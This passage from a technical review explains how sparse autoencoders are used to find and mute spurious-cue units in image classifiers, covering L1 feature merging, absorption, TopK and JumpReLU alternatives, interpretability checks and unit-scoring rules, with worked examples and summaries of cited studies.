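If the bird has its own unit, an image with only the bird incurs an L1 penalty of 1. If the dictionary instead had two mixed units, one pointing along bird plus water and the other along bird minus water, rebuilding the bird would take an activation of 0.71 on each, for a penalty of 1.41. Features that appear separately therefore incur the lowest penalty when each has its own unit, which is why L1 can untangle neurons that mix them. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) reports an early experiment with synthetic activations in which a simple autoencoder with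 an L1 penalty recovered the true features that had generated the data.

The comparison reverses for an image with both features. The activations of separate units sum to 1 + 1 = 2. A single *composite unit* pointing along bird plus water has an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss differs only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for the composite unit.

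Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, made the general argument that L1 favours common combinations over individual features, and that these combinations can crowd out a rare feature altogether if the dictionary is small. A reader commenting on a follow-up post compared 2 with √2 and pointed out that the same reasoning leads people to expect L1 to find true features.

The group sizes in Waterbirds show how strong the incentive is. In this example, "waterbird" and "water" are the only two features, λ = 0.7, and the autoencoder has only two units. The table gives the lowest loss per image, including shrinkage and reconstruction error, for a dictionary with a separate unit for each feature and for one with a composite unit and a water unit.

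| Group | Training images | Units "waterbird" and "water" | Units "waterbird + water" and "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.155 | 0.867 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.578 | 0.872 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| Total over all images | 1,297 | 1,359 | 1,072 |

Landbirds on land contain neither feature and add nothing to the loss. The composite dictionary's total loss is 21% lower, even though it has no separate unit for waterbirds. It represents waterbirds on land badly, but there are only 56 of them. In this toy setting, the composite dictionary has the lower loss once waterbirds on water slightly outnumber waterbirds on land, and in the real training set the ratio is 19 to 1.

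The composite unit activates at 1.06 on waterbirds on water and 0.36 on waterbirds on land. On a labelled set with equal groups, its correlation with water would be 0.41, so the ranking step could easily select it. Muting it would remove everything the code contains about waterbirds, including those on land, the group the repair is supposed to help.

Adding more units doesn't remove the incentive. With three units, the arrangement of this kind with the lowest L1 penalty keeps the composite and adds one unit for waterbirds without water and another for water without waterbirds, for a total of 1,055. A one-layer encoder can do this by giving the two single-feature units negative weights on each other's feature, so that both stay off when the features appear together. Training the autoencoder on balanced groups would weaken the incentive, but that requires labeling every image in the balanced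 set, which this repair is meant to avoid.

This calculation covers only two features of fixed strength. A penultimate layer contains many features of varying strength, and the bird's shape is probably spread over dozens of them, some of which don't appear mainly with water. Ahsan and colleagues' success with ResNet-50 suggests that merging was far from complete in that network.

Sparse autoencoders do merge features in experiments where the true features are known. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, generated data from two pairs of features, like two colours and two shapes, where each example had one feature from each pair. Their L1 autoencoders mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four features, and none of the learning rates or penalty strengths tested reliably prevented this. Even when 75% of the examples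 contained only a single feature, some autoencoders still learned combinations. Till had suggested an extra penalty on directions that are not at right angles, but it did not help in this test.

These models had only two dimensions, and their two pairs of features formed four combinations, as many as there were features. In larger sets, the combinations quickly outnumber the features and each combination becomes rarer, so Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the true features more often. They were less sure about two features that nearly always appear together, as happens with a spurious cue.

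### Absorption and masked training

Merging can also be partial. In *feature absorption*, a unit that seems to represent a general feature stays off in some cases where the feature is present, because a more specific unit is active instead. For example, a unit for "coloured patch" might be active on most images with a patch but inactive on a common type of benign mole, where a unit for "that mole with a patch" is active. Muting the general unit would then leave the patch cue in place on those mole images.

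Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, found absorption in language models by checking whether units for a word's first letter were active on every word they should cover. Changing the number of units or the sparsity did not solve it. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* (2024) reproduced it with synthetic features that occur together. Absorption happened even when two features did not always occur together, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

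Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (April 2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, describe the results of absorption as shortcuts inside the autoencoder. An autoencoder meant to remove a classifier's shortcut can therefore learn one of its own from the same skewed data. To break up the co-occurrence during training, they replace each word or word fragment in the text with "..." with a probability of 30%. They then run the altered text through the language model and train the autoencoder on the resulting activations, using the same loss function as before.

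One of their tests closely resembles repairing an image classifier. It measures how well muting selected units removes a spurious cue while keeping the information needed for the task, and higher scores are better.

| Active units per word | Pythia-160M, normal training | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, normal training | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
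| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

Masking helped a lot in four of the eight comparisons and made little difference in the other four, with three small losses. The absorption score improved most clearly in the sparsest autoencoders, rising by 2.4 points for Pythia and 3.8 for Gemma. Reconstruction worsened slightly, by at most about one point of *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds.

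Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested only text. The equivalent for images would be to hide random regions of each photograph before recording its penultimate vector, so that some waterbird vectors come from images with less visible water. This would need no cue labels. However, the hidden regions could themselves disturb the classifier, much as pasted patches disrupted Nauta and colleagues' network even though it had never been trained on any.

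### Alternatives to L1

Most newer autoencoders have replaced the L1 penalty, mainly to avoid shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest unit activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, with an average of $k$ per input, so a complicated image can use more units than a simple one. JumpReLU gives units a threshold τ and passes on the full activation whenever it exceeds τ.

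Here is what the rules do to four units with projections of 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3:

| Rule | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 2.65 |
| JumpReLU with τ = 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All three produce zeros, but only L1 also shrinks the activations that remain. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced *gated* autoencoders, which determine which units are active separately from estimating how active each one is. The penalty can then affect which units are active while distorting the estimates less.

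None of this removes the incentive to merge features, and penalizing the number of active units may even strengthen it. For an image with both bird and water, a composite unit lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 (29%) and the number of active units from 2 to 1 (50%). TopK creates this incentive only when $k$ is too small for the features in the image, so choosing $k$ well matters a lot.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data with five features, an average of two present in each sample. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder allowed an average of two active units recovered all five features. They then started another autoencoder from this correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active units. Training moved it away from the solution, and the units for the other four features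 each came to include some of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, those units included a negative amount of it.

A larger test had 50 features, 11 of them present on average, but the autoencoder was allowed only five active units. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features, so the wrong dictionary scored better on the usual measure. Allowing too many active units also mixed features together, but many units remained correct, whereas allowing too few made every unit wrong. For muting units, it seems safer to err toward a weaker sparsity constraint. A good reconstruction score with few active units isn't evidence that the cue has its own unit.

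JumpReLU was less sensitive to the penalty strength. With the training method Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, a wide range of strengths led to roughly the right number of active units.

*Matryoshka* autoencoders address absorption more directly. Their dictionaries are nested, so the first few units must be able to rebuild the vector on their own, as must each larger set that includes them. This pushes the early units towards general concepts, because a small dictionary has no room for narrow ones. All the masked-training experiments described above used a Matryoshka design with BatchTopK and still showed absorption, so the nesting reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

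It may also help less with spurious cues than with ordinary hierarchies such as "bird" and "waterbird". In the two-unit example above, merging the "waterbird" and "water" features gave a lower loss, even though the dictionary had room for a unit for each. A small inner dictionary might well combine two features that almost always appear together.

Ahsan and colleagues used only the L1 penalty. The CLIP study trained both L1 and TopK versions, and the section on pretrained encoders compares their effects on group accuracy.

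### How strong the penalty should be

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained L1 autoencoders on the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, the same place in the network that Ahsan and colleagues used. The classifiers sorted photographs into ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches and golf balls. Flovik aimed to find the unit most associated with a class and use its direction to weaken that class in the head.

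An appendix reports that when λ was too low, several units responded to the same class, and suppressing one had little effect because the others remained. Some classes had no unit when λ was too high. This fits the threshold formula, since a larger λ removes any feature whose projection stays below λ/2. The best value differed between networks, and Flovik used 0.001 for the ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the transformer. The appendix gives no accuracy figures for the different settings and leaves a detailed analysis to future work.

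Retraining the autoencoder with ten different random seeds gave ten different dictionaries, but weakening a class had almost the same effect each time. The batch size used to fine-tune the classifier mattered more. With batches of 8 to 16 images, Flovik could suppress every class, but with batches of 64 to 128, some classes resisted even strong suppression.

Unlike the usual design, SALVE's autoencoder has no ReLU in its encoder. Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant, so it can be negative. Such an encoder can only change coordinates, so it can separate features that share neurons, but only if there are no more features than neurons. It also can't apply a threshold, so a unit's activation can be small on many images but is rarely exactly zero. When Flovik applied the same settings to CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, more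 units were shared between classes, including one that responded to babies, boys and girls. Flovik attributes this partly to the limits of a simple linear autoencoder, and the ResNet-18's 512 neurons may be too few for so many classes.

In the CLIP study, researchers measured how λ affects sparsity by training autoencoders with 49,152 units for 768 neurons, using L1 coefficients from 10⁻¹² to 1. The figures below are for the sixth of the transformer's twelve layers. The *CLS token* is the vector in which the transformer collects information about the whole image, so it is the closest equivalent to a penultimate vector.

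| L1 coefficient | Explained variance | Active units, average over all tokens | Active units, CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 76.8% | 368 | 31 |
| 0.00008 | 81.0% | 507 | 40 |
| 0.00005 | 88.2% | 930 | 93 |
| 0.00001 | 98.3% | 1,841 | 1,285 |

Reducing the L1 coefficient λ tenfold multiplied the number of active units by 5 on average, but by 41 for the CLS token. A coefficient that works well for one kind of vector can therefore be far too weak or too strong for another, even within the same layer.

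A sweep like this takes little compute for a penultimate layer because there are only a few thousand vectors to train on. Ahsan and colleagues report results only for λ = 0.7, so it isn't clear how much of their gain depends on that choice. The best way to find out would be to repeat the muting at several values of λ and record the numbers of active and dead units and each group's accuracy at each value.

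## Whether the sparse units are interpretable and used by the classifier

Muting a unit to remove a cue makes sense only if the unit is interpretable and the classifier uses it. A unit is interpretable if it responds to one recognisable thing, such as a coloured patch. The classifier uses a unit if setting that unit to zero changes the logits.

One of Flovik's units had a clear visual theme but mattered less to the classifier than its images suggested. The images that activated it most were churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, so it seemed likely to matter for both classes. When Flovik weakened the unit's direction in the head, accuracy fell on petrol pumps but barely changed on churches, probably because the network has plenty of other evidence for a church, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which would be hard to predict from the images.

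### Inspecting a unit

Researchers usually label a unit by the images that activate it most. If the top 16 are all seascapes, the unit gets the label "water". This works less well when the images have several things in common. If all 16 show ducks on lakes, the unit could represent water, ducks, or the combination. The L1 penalty favours units that represent such combinations.

A *saliency map* shows which part of an image a unit's activation comes from. Flovik's version, Grad-FAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a coarse grid of activations for each neuron. It weights each grid by how strongly the unit depends on it and adds them together. In a ResNet, the penultimate vector contains the average of each grid, so the weights are the unit's encoder weights times a constant. On a photograph of a golf ball, the map for the most active unit highlighted the whole ball,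 another unit's map highlighted the ball's surface texture, and the maps for two more highlighted parts of the club. On a skin photograph, a map could show whether a unit responds to the patch or to the lesion.

Neither method shows which images a unit misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often units miss relevant texts in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. For each unit, they had another language model write ten new texts resembling those that activated it, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 units that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Most of these misses seem to be real. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a unit to be indistinguishable from its genuine examples, close to the 83% for genuine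 examples themselves.

As with feature absorption, muting a patch unit with this fault would leave the cue in place on some images. The fault is easier to check for in a unit that represents a known cue than in an arbitrary unit. The images already have cue labels, so we only need to count how many patch images activate the unit.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned the visual check into a number. Their *monosemanticity score* is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. A separate pretrained network, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Rescaling the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 gives each image a weight $a_n$. The score is the average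 similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A unit active on few images would then score near zero, however similar those images were, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 only make sense if the divisor is the total weight.

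Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on each of two beach photographs and 0.5 on a photograph of a truck. The beach photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the truck photograph. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45. Without the truck photograph, the score would be 0.8.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement by showing people the top 16 images for each of two units or neurons and asking which set looked more similar and focused. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, from 71 people, and used the majority answer. People agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93% when they differed by 0.5 to 0.6. For the largest differences, the main text reports 93.5% agreement and the appendix reports 100%.

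### Whether sparsity raises the score

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and varied the average number of units allowed to be active per image. The table gives their results for CLIP's last layer.

| Active units per image | Mean score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
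| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |
| CLIP's own neurons, no autoencoder | 0.01 | – |

A stricter limit raised the score but worsened the reconstruction. The gain over neurons doesn't depend on having more units. Even in an autoencoder with as many units as the layer has neurons, about 90% of the units scored higher than the neurons.

These autoencoders use BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested L1 on a synthetic model with known features. The model compressed 32 features into 8 neurons, which represented 22 of the features well, and Bal trained autoencoders on the result. Raising the L1 penalty weight λ from 0.003 to 0.1 reduced the average number of active units from 14.7 to 4.4 and increased the share of the 22 features with a closely matching unit direction from 15% to 77%. Sparsity from L1 can therefore help separate features, at least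 in a small model.

The comparison with neurons is less impressive than it looks. A typical unit in the autoencoder with 20 active units scored about 0.15 higher than a neuron, and people agreed with the score only 66% of the time at differences of that size. The neurons' scores are also suspiciously uniform, averaging 0.0135 in every layer with hardly any spread. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, the neurons' average rose to 0.48, again with little spread.

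This is probably because neurons are somewhat active on nearly every image, so their scores are close to the average similarity of two random images, even if their top 16 images all show the same thing. The score therefore partly measures how often a unit is inactive, and sparse autoencoders are designed to keep units inactive on most images.

A unit can also score high when it represents more than the cue. Photographs of waterbirds on water resemble one another more than photographs of water with all kinds of birds do, so a unit for "waterbird on water" would probably score higher than a unit for water alone, even though it would be the worse one to mute.

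### How a unit affects the logits

For an autoencoder on the penultimate layer, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each unit matters. Putting the rebuilt vector into the head gives

$$\ell_c = b_c + w_c \cdot b_d + \sum_{j} h_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

where $w_c$ is the list of head weights for class $c$. Unit $j$ adds $h_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$ to the logit, which is its activation times the match between its direction and the class's weights. Muting the unit removes exactly this amount. A unit has no effect if it is inactive or if its direction is at right angles to the weights.

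The toy skin classifier has weights of 2 for the lesion and −3 for the patch. A unit whose direction has a lesion part of 0.83 and a patch part of 0.55 adds 2 × 0.83 − 3 × 0.55 to the "malignant" logit for each unit of activation, which is zero apart from rounding. Muting this unit would not change any decision, even if it were active on every image with a patch and on no others. With more than two classes, the decision depends on the differences between the logits, so a unit that raises all of them equally doesn't affect it either.

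Researchers have tested units in three ways. Forcing a unit to a high activation tests its direction, checking whether it is active at all tests its activation, and zeroing it on real images tests the product of the two.

### Steerability

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* introduces a measure called *steerability*, based on forcing units on. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with any list of words, and the researchers used a list of 5,000. They recorded the probability $P_{i,v}$ of each word $v$ for each image $i$, set one unit to 150 at every position in the image, and recorded the new probability $\tilde{P}_{i,v}$. Steerability adds up the squared changes over the words and averages them over the images:

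$$S = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde{P}_{i,v} - P_{i,v}\right)^2$$

If forcing the unit on moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that had almost none before, $S$ is $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$, so the threshold of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words. In an L1 autoencoder on the last of CLIP's twelve layers, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled units (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

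A similar share of CLIP's own neurons was steerable, but there are far fewer neurons than sparse units. In a sample of a quarter of each, the neurons could promote about 50 of the 5,000 words and the units about 550. The units could promote more words because there were more of them. The sample contained 64 times as many units as neurons, but the units could promote only 11 times as many words.

Steerability is only indirect evidence about muting, because it measures what a unit's direction can do at a very high activation, while muting removes only the activation the unit has on real images. The score also doesn't depend on whether the promoted words are related, so a unit that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as well as one that does the same for two related words. A low score also doesn't rule out a cue unit. One unit promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground",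 but no single word stood out, and the researchers suspect that their list lacked the right one. A unit for a photograph's background could easily behave like this.

### Blurring a region and zeroing its unit

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared removing a feature from the picture with removing its unit from the network. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 units on the activations just before the layer that averages over the image, where the network still has a separate vector for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid.

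Sharma then picked eight units that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each unit, the test used the 50 image patches that activated it most. The table gives averages over the eight units, and the effects of zeroing are relative to an autoencoder with no units zeroed.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
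|---|---|---|
| Blur the unit's top cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 cells around it | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zero the unit in its top cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the unit in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0% |
| Zero a random unit in all 49 cells | 0.000 | 0% |

The gap between the effects of blurring and zeroing was widest for a unit that mostly responded to the fairings under the wings. Blurring the region around its top cell changed 54% of the predictions, while zeroing the unit everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.012. From the blurring results alone, one could easily have concluded that this unit was important to the classifier.

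Blurring removes everything in the region, including whatever activates other units, so I would expect a larger effect. The random regions are also a weak control, because some probably contain mostly sky or runway. Similarly, a random unit is likely to be inactive on any given image, and zeroing an inactive unit does nothing. A better control would zero a random unit that is about as active as the chosen one.

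Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many units. An L1 penalty that was too weak may have contributed to this. Sharma's loss averages the squared error over 768 coordinates and the activations over 8,192 units, with a coefficient of 0.01. In the form used by Ahsan and colleagues, this is a λ of about 0.0009, compared with their 0.7. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations, but the autoencoder reconstructed 99.8% of the variance, which also suggests a weak penalty. Flovik saw the same pattern when λ was too low.

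The study shows that testing units one at a time can miss a cue that a dozen of them share. It doesn't show that muting fails, since the repair mutes many units at once. At 1% of all units, the repair would have muted 82 of Sharma's 8,192.

The units were not pure, either. For three of the eight units, all 50 top patches came from a single aircraft family. One of these three responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and sometimes to its engines, so it may represent the 737 as much as landing gear.

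### Units with the right direction that are never active

Bal's synthetic model lets us check units against the true features. For each of the 22 well-represented features, Bal found the unit whose direction matched it best and counted the match as a success if the cosine between the two directions, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90. Bal also presented each feature on its own 500 times and recorded whether its best-matching unit was active. Bal did this for two TopK autoencoders, a good one with four active units per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

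In the good autoencoder, all 22 features had a matching unit, but two of those units, both with cosines above 0.999, were never active when their feature was present. In the poor one, 18 features had a matching unit, and three of those units were never active. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77%, from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 units were inactive. The abstract describes these inactive units as having passed the 0.90 threshold, but the paper's account of that run identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

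The inactive units come from features that share a direction with opposite signs. The network can store two features this way if they rarely occur together, and the autoencoder then learns a single unit for both. Because ReLU lets only positive values through, the unit is active for one feature and never for the other. Muting the unit does nothing to the second feature, but forcing it to a negative value strongly activates that feature. A unit can therefore do well in a steering test for a feature and still be useless for muting it.

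Water and land backgrounds are natural candidates for such a pair, since no Waterbirds image has both. Ranking units by correlation with the cue, as Ahsan and colleagues do, would place such a unit low, because it is never active when the cue is present. Methods that choose units by direction could still select it.

Most of the matched units in the good autoencoder worked well, and zeroing one typically changed its own feature about 134 times as much as the average other feature. Bal also audited a published autoencoder for GPT-2, an older language model. Only seven of 83 concepts had a matching unit, even at a looser threshold, and one of those units was inactive, which leaves too few to estimate a rate. Bal did not test an image classifier.

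### Different seeds, different units

Retraining an autoencoder with a new random seed can give a different set of units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with about 131,000 units, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the units are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

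Flovik's ten dictionaries also differed, yet all ten weakened any given class almost equally well, and the same classes were always the hardest to suppress. These results are compatible because one autoencoder might divide patches by colour and another by size, but muting all the patch units would remove much the same information.

Flovik's test was easy, though, because each class had a strongly associated unit. A spurious cue is usually a weaker signal mixed up with a class, so its units may vary more in what else they contain. Stable class suppression is encouraging for cue muting, but cue muting itself still needs to be tested with several seeds.

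### What to check before calling a unit a cue unit

Top-activating images are a good way to find candidates. Before muting one, it is worth making these checks on images that played no part in choosing it:

1. Compare the unit's activation with and without the cue, separately for each class. The composite unit in the two-unit Waterbirds example correlated with water, but it was inactive on landbirds whether or not there was water. A real water unit should respond to water behind both kinds of bird.

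2. Change only the cue in an image. A patch unit should become active when a patch is pasted beside a lesion and inactive when the patch is painted out. It should change little when the lesion is replaced and the patch stays.

3. Calculate the unit's contribution to the difference between the logits, $h_j\,(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot u_j$, on images with the cue. On ISIC, a patch unit should favour "benign". If it favours "malignant", muting it will make the classifier miss more cancers.

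4. Mute the candidates together and measure each group's accuracy. Compare this with the same autoencoder when no units are muted, which separates the effect of muting from that of imperfect reconstruction, and with muting equally active units chosen at random.

5. Train the autoencoder again with other seeds and choose the units by the same rule. The unit numbers will differ, so the comparison should be between the resulting group accuracies. If these vary widely, the improvement may depend on a lucky dictionary.

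## Choosing which units to mute

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of units, too many to check by hand. Most repair methods therefore score every unit automatically and mute the ones with the highest scores. The scoring rules differ in which labels they require and in how likely they are to give a high score to a unit that encodes a core feature rather than the cue.

### Correlation and mean difference

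Ahsan and colleagues label each image $i$ in a small set with $s_i = 1$ if it contains the cue and $s_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The score of unit $j$ is the Pearson correlation between its activations $h_{ij}$ and these labels:

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (h_{ij} - \bar h_j)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_{ij} - \bar h_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar h_j$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the images. The score is 1 if the unit's activation follows the cue perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation.

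The rule in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* compares averages instead. It selects every unit whose mean activation on images with the cue, $m_j^1$, exceeds its mean activation on images without it, $m_j^0$, by more than a threshold τ:

$$m_j^1 - m_j^0 > \tau$$

The researchers computed these averages on the whole training set, so they needed a cue label for every training image. They tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 at each layer and chose among them by group accuracy on validation images, so those images needed class and cue labels too.

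The two scores are closely related. If half the images contain the cue, the correlation simplifies to

$$r_j = \frac{m_j^1 - m_j^0}{2\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation. Correlation is therefore the mean difference measured against how much the unit varies, and the two can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.5 on every image with a patch and 0 on all others. Its correlation is 1 and its mean difference is 0.5. Another unit responds only to yellow patches, with an activation of 10 on a fifth of the patch images and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation is just 0.33, but its mean difference is 2. If the two directions match the head's weights equally well, the yellow-patch unit has four times as much influence on the average logit, and correlation would still rank it far lower.

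### Scores that use the unit's direction

Neither rule considers what a unit does to the output. A method called DIAL adds this by multiplying the mean difference by a measure of direction. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it for models like CLIP that match images with text. The score of unit $j$ for a cue value $a$, such as "male", is

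$$S_{j,a} = (m_j^{+} - m_j^{-})\,\cos(u_j, e_a)$$

where $u_j$ is the unit's direction and $e_a$ is the model's vector for a text describing the cue. No one has to label the images, because the model itself sorts them into those that match the text (with mean activation $m_j^{+}$) and those that don't ($m_j^{-}$). The user only has to name the cue.

Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested each half of the score separately. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group after the repair.

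| Model and data | Mean difference alone | Text similarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CelebA | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CelebA | 83.3% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 68.9% | 50.3% | 68.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| BiomedCLIP, ISIC | 68.4% | 55.8% | 68.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 48.3% | 34.5% | 48.3% |

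Mean difference alone did about as well as the full score on every dataset. Text similarity alone was good enough on CelebA but much worse on most of the others. Yalavarthi and colleagues think land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture, which would explain the Waterbirds results. The gap on X-rays may amount to only four images, since the percentages would fit a worst group of 29.

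DIAL's score adapts an earlier one that measures direction with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on stored activations to predict the cue. For an image classifier with a fixed head, the head's own weights would be a natural replacement for the text vector:

$$(m_j^1 - m_j^0)\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

The units' scores add up to the difference between the average logit for class $c$ on images with the cue and on images without it, calculated from the rebuilt vectors. Ahsan and colleagues could have computed these scores from the labels they already had.

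But such *attribution* scores may not always be better than correlation. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) compared the two for removing demographic bias from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Correlation worked better for bias related to education, where muting the units chosen by attribution increased the overall bias.

### Rules that need no cue labels

DIAL still needs someone to name the cue. A variant called DIAL+ instead looks for units that could be responsible for mistakes. It zeroes each unit in turn and records whether the model's prediction for an image changes. It then selects suspicious images, which either resemble another class more than the predicted one or have nearest neighbours that mostly have a different predicted class. The units that most often change the prediction on these images when zeroed are treated as spurious. Zeroing a core feature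 can also change a prediction, so DIAL+ could wrongly treat core features as spurious.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the classifier's known mistakes. Their method needs class labels, but not cue labels or a name for the cue. It uses *non-negative matrix factorization* instead of a sparse autoencoder. This factorization approximates activations as weighted sums of a few directions, with no negative weights. They use ten directions per class, which they call concepts.

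For every misclassified image, they calculate the small change in the activations that would most reduce the error, and take a step in that direction:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $a$ is the activation vector, $L$ is the classification loss and $d$ is the step size. They then check which concepts the step switched on or off. Let $I_k$ be 1 if concept $k$ is active and 0 if not. The score of concept $k$ for a class is

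$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{missed}}\left[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\right] + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{false alarms}}\left[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\right]\right)$$

Missed images belong to the class but were classified as something else, and false alarms belong to another class but were classified as this one. Suppose a classifier misses 20 waterbirds and mistakes 10 landbirds for waterbirds. If the correction switches the water concept on for 18 of the missed waterbirds and off for 8 of the false alarms, the concept's score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The bird-shape concept is already active on 17 of the missed waterbirds, so the correction can switch it on for only three. If it switches the concept on for those three and off for two false alarms, the score is (0.15 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.175. Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept that scores above 0.55.

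With two classes and a linear head, the correction moves every missed waterbird in the same direction, increasing both the bird and water concepts. Their scores differ only because the bird concept was already active. If earlier layers have lost the bird's shape, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found can happen, the bird concept will be inactive on the missed images and may score as high as water.

On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly responded to backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues chose that threshold partly by comparing scores with masks showing where the birds were, so they used some cue information to develop the method. They also found that no concept in an unbiased digit classifier scored above 0.7, but some may have scored above 0.55. The method could therefore suppress harmless concepts in a network that has no shortcut.

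In their CelebA experiment, ranking concepts by correlation with the gender label could easily have missed the ones selected for suppression. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the selected concepts had a mean absolute correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the others. Suppressing them still raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points, although the random control varied widely between runs. The patches that activated these concepts most seemed to show the shape and length of hair, which partly reflect gender.

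| Rule | What it measures | Labels and other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and colleagues | Correlation with the cue | Cue labels for a small set with equal groups, or for one class |
| CLIP study | Mean activation with the cue minus mean without | Cue labels for the training set, class and cue labels for validation |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues (DIAL) | Mean difference times text similarity | A name for the cue and a model that matches images with text |
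| Vitry and colleagues | How often corrections add or remove a concept | Class labels and enough mistakes |

### Why the labelled images must be balanced

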